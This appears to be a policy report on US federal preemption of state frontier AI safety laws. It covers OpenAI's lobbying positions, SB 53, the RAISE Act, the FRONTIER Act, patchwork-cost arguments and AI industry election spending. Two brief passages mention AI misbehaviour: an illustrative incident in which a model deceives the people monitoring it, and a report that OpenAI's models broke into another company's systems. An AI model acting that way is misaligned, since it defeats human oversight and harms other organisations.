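Altman visited Congress in the first week of June to promote the blueprint. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that he would ask for more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing and oppose any requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt profits if they slowed releases, and that OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing.

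OpenAI's blueprint proposed mandatory evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. This went further than Trump, who had just asked companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* was therefore only partly right to describe the visit as an effort to keep federal testing voluntary. OpenAI opposed letting CAISI act on the results. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

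CAISI would also have to finish the mandatory test by a deadline set in law. If it ran out of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. That could easily happen, because CAISI's budget was only $15 million a year, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). Altman's request for more money was therefore important to the plan. Without the money, the test might often end with no result.

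The Next Web considered this position consistent with OpenAI's past. It matched what Altman told senators in May 2025, when he said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, but not his testimony of May 2023, when he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses.

### The four California bills

On September 9, 2026, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills. He wrote that the company had not endorsed some of them before but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

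| Bill | What it would do | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designate independent organizations to assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Register AI auditors and set standards for them | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and equipment makers |

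Only SB 1119 would place heavy new duties on OpenAI, and Lehane noted that it built on safety measures the company already had. OpenAI endorsed the four bills after they had passed the legislature and needed only Governor Newsom's signature. The endorsements still mattered because Newsom had vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024, but OpenAI took much less risk than if it had supported the bills while legislators could still make them stricter.

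SB 813 was the most surprising choice. In July Lehane had told states to leave highly technical reviews to Washington, but two months later OpenAI supported a state system for independent technical assessments. He said the company still preferred a federal requirement but thought California could help set the rules until Congress acted. He added that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which was more favorable to state experiments than his July warning about policy creep.

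Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to a report by Ramos on the website of the California television station KION. His office called them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments. It is less clear what he did with SB 1119 and AB 1864.

### Where the other companies stood

Anthropic supported state laws earlier than OpenAI did. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, calling it too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, before the legislature had passed it. The company also said it preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, so its disagreement with OpenAI was mostly about what should happen while there was no federal law.

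OpenAI wanted a weaker state requirement before SB 53 passed and came to support the law afterwards. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with technology companies, naming OpenAI and Meta. Lehane later listed SB 53 among the laws his company "has supported".

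Google also asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, argued instead that states should punish harmful uses of AI under their ordinary laws and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. The White House framework divides power in nearly the same way. Under that division, states would not be able to pass a law like SB 53, which imposes duties on developers before anyone has misused a model.

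### How much OpenAI's position changed

In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary testing, but by June 2026 it wanted federal law to require tests, yearly audits and incident reports, and to penalize companies that failed to comply. It also wrote that federal law should not include "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". These proposals suggest that OpenAI was not only trying to escape regulation.

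OpenAI wanted relief from state rules in 2025, and in 2026 it still wanted Congress to override state frontier safety laws. The main change in its position on state power was that states would act first and Congress would copy their laws. This is a gain for state legislators who care about what the rules require, but those who want the power to write stricter rules later would have no more of it than under the original proposal.

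The timing suggests that political defeat was part of the reason. Congress had rejected preemption twice by the end of 2025, and states kept passing laws. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor in June that "states are getting out ahead of the federal preemption". Supporting existing laws is a sensible tactic for a company that can't stop them, especially if it can help choose which ones Congress copies. But Lehane's explanation, that the models had become more capable, is also plausible. By September OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which would give any developer good reason to reconsider.

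This evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. A federal bill that imposed the same duties as a minimum, without preempting state laws, would be a clearer test. OpenAI would have to choose between the safety rules it says are urgent and the exclusive federal regulation it has wanted since 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill closest to OpenAI's plan began as a draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft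 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Many states objected. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

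The sponsors then introduced the main safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the bill's narrower preemption had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. This preemption would be permanent, whereas the broader preemption in the June draft would have expired after three years.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

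- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification related to those risks
- reporting of safety incidents to government

SB 53 would then lose its safety framework, most of the model report and the 15-day incident deadline. The employee protections would probably survive, because the section concerns disclosures by developers, not by their staff. Their survival matters because the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) lists no federal protection for whistleblowers. CalCompute would also survive. California might keep a few trivial parts of the model report, such as the list of languages a model supports.

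The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations created after Congress passes the act, which would let California go on enforcing SB 53. A court would probably reject this reading, because the summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if existing ones are exempt. "New" could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state might be able to enforce its own copy of a federal duty. Congress could settle the matter by deleting or defining the word.

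Most of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed would be at less risk of preemption. AB 1864 regulates DNA suppliers, and the savings clause for laws about harm to minors should protect most of SB 1119. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate assessors and auditors, although California could not use them to require developers to undergo a new catastrophic-risk audit. The act would therefore displace most of the law that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken, while leaving in place much of what it endorsed in September.

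Californians would get some stronger rules in exchange. SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, while the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, a condition the federal definition doesn't include. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules by opting in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

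The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, but the preemption section has no delayed start, so states might lose the power to enforce their laws before the federal rules were ready.

The act would also give the federal government the veto that OpenAI didn't want CAISI to have. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Developers would not need approval before each release, so Altman could support the bill without dropping that objection, but he would have to accept that the government can stop a model. The section would also bar other agencies and the president from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

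### The other federal proposals alive in late 2026

In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to try to prevent catastrophes when they design their products. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

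On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Without a published text, nobody can tell which parts of SB 53 would survive. A duty of care could give courts more power over developers than SB 53 does, so its effect on safety would depend on who could sue under it.

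Democrats were also preparing their own proposals. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

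The table compares the proposals that would displace state law in some way. It includes the CATS Act, the antitrust exemption, because that bill would also override state law, though on a different subject.

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 | State law it would displace | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Main duties fall |
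| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Main duties suspended |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | No published text in September; talks stalled | State AI laws, with the scope unsettled | Unknown |
| CATS Act | In committee in both chambers | State antitrust laws, as applied to covered AI security cooperation | None |

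The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the CATS Act, it will expire in January if Congress doesn't pass it. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan one. On November 19, after her party had won the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

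## Is one national rule better than many state rules?

The most common argument for preemption is that states are creating what Google called a "chaotic patchwork" of rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget. This is plausible in principle, because a developer sells the same model in every state, and complying with 50 sets of rules could cost far more than complying with one without making anyone safer. Whether that is happening depends on how many state laws there are, who must follow them, and whether their requirements differ.

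### What the 781 bills were

The figure of 781 bills in OpenAI's proposal to the White House (Lehane, 2025) came from a tracker kept by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation for its clients. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include study committees, school budgets, self-driving cars and facial recognition.

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 AI bills by late November 2025, of which states had enacted 136, or 12%. The table sorts those laws by what they do.

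| Main effect of the law | Laws enacted by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 |
| Creates no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 26 |
| Limits only the government's own use of AI | 19 |
| Puts duties on businesses that use AI | 16 |
| Puts narrow duties on developers, mostly of chatbots | 6 |
| Puts broad duties on developers | 4 |

Of the 136 laws, only California's SB 53 was aimed at the safety of frontier models. The other three laws with broad duties included a Texas ban on using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, and a California law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm by itself. New York's RAISE Act became the second law on frontier model safety in December.

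Narrower counts also show that few bills pass. Consumer Federation of America (2025) compared a database of 1,065 state AI bills with a tracker limited to general rules for private organizations. The tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 210 bills that could affect private companies' use of AI, of which about 20 passed their legislatures.

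In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler estimated that about 40% of the bills weren't really about AI, about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, and about 80% of state bills never become law. Of 1,000 bills, that would leave 600 about AI, 60 with requirements for developers, and 12 that pass. MultiState's count of ten laws with duties for developers is close to that.

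These figures make OpenAI's 781 a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, but they don't show that the burden is trivial. One strict law can cost companies more than 100 study committees do, and companies also spend money fighting bills that fail. Virginia's legislature passed a broad AI discrimination bill in 2025, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Former White House adviser Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, put the number of substantively regulatory bills at several dozen, which he called "still a lot".

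The number of bills rose again in 2026, to more than 1,500 by June, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Deepfakes were again a popular subject, with 188 bills in 38 states by March (Free State Foundation, 2026). But Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that states had enacted 109 laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier. Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier safety bill in that period, although Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

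### Whether the frontier laws conflict

Adler asked critics of state regulation to point to actual contradictions between laws instead of citing the number of bills. California and New York are the obvious states to compare, because both regulate the same few companies.

The two laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk the same way. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes their requirements for safety frameworks as largely identical. The table compares the main duties, using the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and *S. 8828* (New York State Senate).

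| Duty | California | New York | Can a company satisfy both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Covers ten topics | Covers the same ten, "in detail" | Yes, with one document |
| Report on each new model | Required | Same contents | Yes, with one document |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Yes, by meeting New York's deadline |
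| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Yes, by reporting every three months |
| Ownership statement and fees | None | New statement at least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | New York adds a duty |
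| Whistleblower protection | Required | None | California adds a duty |

Suppose a developer determines at noon on a Monday that its model has deceived the people monitoring it, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York requires a report by noon on Thursday, and California's deadline is more than a week later. The company can write one report and send it to both states by Thursday.

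None of these duties prevents a developer from obeying the other state's law, but the differences still add to the work of complying. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's. But New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer had had to comply with both.

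Both states also let their regulators accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's own, as long as the federal rule is about as strict. New York would still require a copy of the report. Congress could therefore give companies a single reporting system without preempting either law.

California's legislators accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within their own state. SB 53 bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks Los Angeles and San Francisco shouldn't write separate frontier AI laws has some reason to worry about 50 states doing so.

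The laws could also diverge later. New York's regulator can write new rules without going back to the legislature, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The audit requirement adds a duty without contradicting the other two laws, but if several states set different audit standards, a company could have to pay for much the same work more than once.

### What a patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual total. The think tank's supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all have an interest in avoiding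 strict state laws.

The researchers estimated what strict privacy rules cost a business and modeled what would happen if states across the country adopted them. They included compliance costs and broader economic losses, such as less effective advertising. They did not subtract the value of privacy to consumers.

In 2019 the same think tank estimated that one strict national privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that the strictness of the rules affects cost at least as much as the number of legislatures writing them. The trillion-dollar estimate for privacy laws is therefore weak evidence about the cost of state frontier AI laws, which are nearly identical to one another and apply to far fewer companies.

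The claim that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most, because they have fewer lawyers, is a weak objection to the frontier laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

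To estimate the cost roughly, suppose each state law requires two extra employees who cost $300,000 a year each. Laws in three states would cost a developer $1.8 million a year, or 0.36% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. If all 50 states passed laws and the developer could reuse none of its work, the cost would be $30 million a year, or 6% of revenue. The patchwork argument therefore depends mostly on what states will do later.

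The argument is stronger for chatbots. Brennen counted 14 new state laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, eight from states fully controlled by Republicans and six from states fully controlled by Democrats. The laws differ on how to check users' ages and what parents may supervise. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that their requirements are also becoming more aggressive. A startup can build a chatbot on another company's model for very little money, so these laws reach much smaller companies.

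Yet under most of the preemption plans, a startup would still have to follow many different chatbot laws, because the plans leave child protection to the states or cover only catastrophic risk. The few state laws these plans would replace are similar to one another and apply to large companies.

### When one state sets policy for everyone

A large state's law can affect people who never voted for its legislators. By December 2025, New York and California were setting "de facto safety rules" for frontier companies nationwide, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California's SB 53 isn't limited to developers based in the state, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but almost any model sold online meets that condition.

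Whether one state's law causes a problem for people in other states depends on what it requires. If California makes OpenAI publish its safety framework, Texans can read it too, and they can still buy the same model. But if California banned the model, OpenAI might have to change or delay it for Texans as well. This objection would have been much stronger against the earlier version of New York's law, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, than against the version the governor signed.

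A national decision is fairer when a rule determines which products everyone can buy, because voters in every state are represented in Congress. But Congress can already override California's rules by passing a conflicting statute. So far, it hasn't adopted a national policy on frontier AI that California could be undermining.

### Federal secrets and expertise

The federal government has information that states don't. An evaluator may need classified information to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, and most state officials can't see it. CAISI, the federal testing body, already has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

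This is a good reason for federal officials to do the most sensitive testing, but California and New York don't ask state officials to test anything. A state attorney general doesn't need a security clearance to check whether a company met a reporting deadline.

States can hire experts if they're willing to pay. New York is setting up an office for this in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers the office oversees. It would be wasteful for all 50 states to do the same, and that is the strongest argument from expertise for a national rule, but only a few states have tried so far.

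### The China argument

In OpenAI's 2025 submission, Lehane wrote that China could benefit from state laws because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Opponents of New York's RAISE Act argued that state regulation would help China win the race for AI leadership, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it only put companies' voluntary commitments into law.

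Lehane was right about enforcement. SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets. Chinese developers still face rules at home, including security assessments and registration for many public chatbots.

The argument also depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter. Even if the American lead is as short as Meserole estimated, publishing a safety framework or filing an incident report seems unlikely to use up much of it, particularly since the major developers were publishing frameworks before the laws required it. Neither California nor New York lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. The federal government has interfered more directly. In June 2026, as CSIS recounts, it barred people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models.

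If delay helps China, a strict federal law would be as harmful as a strict state one, so the argument supports lighter rules at every level. It is also hard to reconcile with companies' requests for permission to slow down together, since the pauses under discussion could last months, whereas an incident report takes days. A company could consistently hold both positions if it would pause only when Chinese developers did too, but then it should explain how it would get them to agree.

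### What states have learned, and what Congress might leave empty

Opponents of preemption often call the states laboratories of democracy, because one state can try a policy before others copy it. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. It then delayed the law and scaled it back significantly in 2026. No other state enacted a similar law in 2025. If Congress had adopted Colorado's version first, the mistake would have applied nationwide and been harder to undo.

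Legislators in California and New York considered requiring independent evaluation but dropped the idea after opposition. Illinois kept the requirement, so other states will be able to see what it costs and whether auditors find anything.

CSIS found, however, that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones resembling existing industry practice became law. States may therefore have learned more about what companies will accept than about what makes AI safer. There is also little evidence yet about the laws' results. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, so if Congress preempted both laws now, it would do so before seeing either summary.

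States have at least acted faster than Congress. California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, while Fortune (2026) described Congress as stalled in June 2026. Speed matters most if Congress removes state laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

Newer proposals have improved on this by including federal duties. The draft Great American AI Act combined its three-year freeze on state development laws with twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Critics could still object that these duties were too weak.

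### What the public and state officials want

Polls suggest that Americans want AI regulation, but not necessarily from the states. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, surveyed 3,128 adults. About 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. A supporter of a strict federal ceiling could have given the same answer as a supporter of SB 53.

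The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed preemption, asked a more relevant question through the polling company YouGov in late 2025, while Congress was considering preemption in the defense bill. Voters opposed blocking state AI laws by about three to one, and many were unsure. But a question about taking power away from states tends to get a negative answer. Asking whether the country needs "one clear national standard" instead of "50 conflicting laws" would probably get a more favorable one. With either wording, voters would not know whether federal protections would replace the state ones they lost, which might decide the issue for many of them.

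State officials of both parties have mostly opposed preemption:

- **Attorneys general.** Forty signed a bipartisan letter against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and 36 signed another in November against preemption through the defense bill.
- **Governors.** Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the moratorium. Support for a pause also crossed party lines: Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, was open to one.
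- **Legislators.** In June 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against the moratorium.

These officials, like the companies, have an interest in the outcome, because they would lose power under preemption. The Republican opposition is still informative, because those governors and attorneys general opposed a policy that their party's leaders in Washington favored.

### Floor, ceiling or moratorium

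The patchwork argument supports a federal ceiling on details that add cost but no protection. Congress could create a single incident form and deadline, and have a federal office forward each report to the states. That would remove most of the duplication between California and New York while letting Illinois keep its audits. If states later passed contradictory laws, Congress would have a better reason for a broader ceiling.

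A ceiling also makes sense for tests that depend on classified information and for decisions to block a model nationwide. It should take effect only when a federal agency has the staff and legal power to do the work. Otherwise Congress would take a decision away from states without giving it to anyone else.

The arguments about gaps and experimentation support a floor for most other safety duties. The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters especially if Congress copies SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. A state could add inspections to a federal floor at that level, but under a ceiling everyone would have to wait for Congress to fix the weakness.

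A moratorium is the hardest option to justify. Complaints about frontier regulation concern a handful of similar laws, but a broad moratorium would also stop states from enforcing rules on deepfakes, chatbots and health insurance. A short moratorium might be reasonable if Congress were about to pass a replacement, but companies that preferred no rules would benefit if Congress delayed. Congress could avoid that incentive by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

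## How the companies apply pressure

AI companies press for preemption and antitrust relief mainly by lobbying officials and spending on elections. They also publish policy papers and fund groups that campaign alongside them. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics. Disclosure laws make more information public about the election spending than about the other activities.

| Method | What the law makes public | What can stay private |
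|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | Spending each quarter, subjects, lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted | Which officials they met and what they asked for |
| Super PACs | Donors, and spending for or against each candidate | The original source of money that arrives through another organization |
| Policy papers | Nothing beyond the paper itself | Who used the paper to draft a bill |
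| Funded allies | In some states, the sponsors of campaign committees | Most donations to nonprofits and think tanks |
| Subpoenas | Whatever ends up in a court file | Everything else, unless the recipient speaks out |

### What the lobbying reports show

Companies that employ lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter, but they can describe what they lobbied about in very few words. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses $890,000 spent lobbying on artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It lists neither antitrust nor preemption. Republican leaders were deciding that quarter whether to put preemption in the defense bill, and the report doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied them about it.

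The lobbying subjects OpenAI listed barely changed in the first half of 2026. Its question to Congress about a slowdown became public in September, so it would belong in the report for July to September. The headline *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) suggests that antitrust came up that quarter, but it doesn't name the labs, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI listed it.

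Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is far more detailed and names more than a dozen bills. It doesn't mention antitrust or preemption either, but it lists distillation and the AI provisions of the annual defense bill. Representative Latta tried to add the antitrust exemption to that bill in June. The report would be accurate whether Anthropic lobbied for the exemption, lobbied against it or ignored it.

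The reports also show where lobbyists used to work. One Anthropic lobbyist was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, according to the company's report for the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's Chan Park was general counsel for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Legis1. The CATS Act is now before that committee.

Chief executives mostly don't appear in lobbying reports, because the law counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their work time on lobbying. Altman met the Speaker of the House and the Democratic leaders of both chambers in June, which the public learned from Semafor's reporting rather than from legally required disclosures.

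The table shows each company's total spending on federal lobbying. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2025 totals for Meta and Google come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
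| Google | $13.1 million, for its parent company Alphabet | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.7 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Its quarterly spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TheFly's *Meta tops tech lobbying spending in Q3, Axios reports*.

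Lobbying spending was still rising in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold.

These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Meta's included children's online safety and privacy, so its $26.3 million is a poor measure of how hard it pushed for preemption. Bloomberg Government counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025. Preemption was a dominant subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

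For *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen searched lobbying disclosures for terms such as artificial intelligence, data centers and autonomous vehicles. It found more than 3,500 lobbyists working on these issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count shows how widespread the interest is, but it is a poor measure of pressure because someone who raised AI in one meeting counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. It also doesn't distinguish lobbyists who want weaker rules from those who want stricter ones.

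### Leading the Future and the race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. By June 2026, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and others, according to a Politico article on Encode's website. The group says it wants a strong national framework for AI, and it threatened to oppose candidates whose policies "stifle innovation".

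Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described the method as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Even one candidate's defeat in an expensive campaign could make other politicians cautious.

Leading the Future tried this on Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, and he narrowly lost in June 2026. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. That month OpenAI was recommending the final, weaker version of the act to Congress as a model, so Brockman's donations are an unreliable guide to his company's policy.

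Leading the Future became more cautious afterwards. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. In September, more than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign workers urged party leaders to refuse its money, Axios reported. The group still chose four House Democrats to support with a six-figure sum in each district.

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, although its network had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Sledge calculated that the main AI networks on both sides had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He attributed this to public anger about data centers and jobs. That is plausible, though a group can also use leftover money to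 influence the next Congress.

Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules. When a committee's filing names only an intermediary, voters can't see where the money went next.

The November results were poor for the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that candidates backed by crypto or AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so these figures are weak evidence about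 AI money alone.

A super PAC's overall win rate is even less informative. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent its general-election money mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. They may still be grateful for the support.

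### Meta's committees and the money for regulation

Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which it started with $20 million. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million in total, beginning with races in Texas and Illinois. State committees often report to state agencies, which makes their spending harder to add up. Sledge and White studied races for Congress, so their figures don't show whether Meta's state candidates won.

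Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Amodei gave it $1 million. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that his company gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations.

Sledge noted that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The restriction has less effect than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can free up other donations for elections. Suppose a group has $5 million from other donors and plans to spend $2 million of it on policy advertising. If Anthropic pays for the advertising, the group can spend the whole $5 million on elections without violating the restriction.

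In the most expensive AI race of the year, super PACs spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. Groups that favor tough AI rules spent more than $18 million on advertisements supporting him, about $12 million of it from Public First's network. This spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

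Public First's co-leader Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed that the industry's critics could raise money too. Carson has a reason to present a loss that way, but Leading the Future's retreat from negative campaigns supports his claim.

Anthropic's spending has drawn much the same criticism as its rivals'. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the *New York Post* that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". No one can tell from campaign filings whether Anthropic is protecting the public or its market position, since it would make the same donations in either case.

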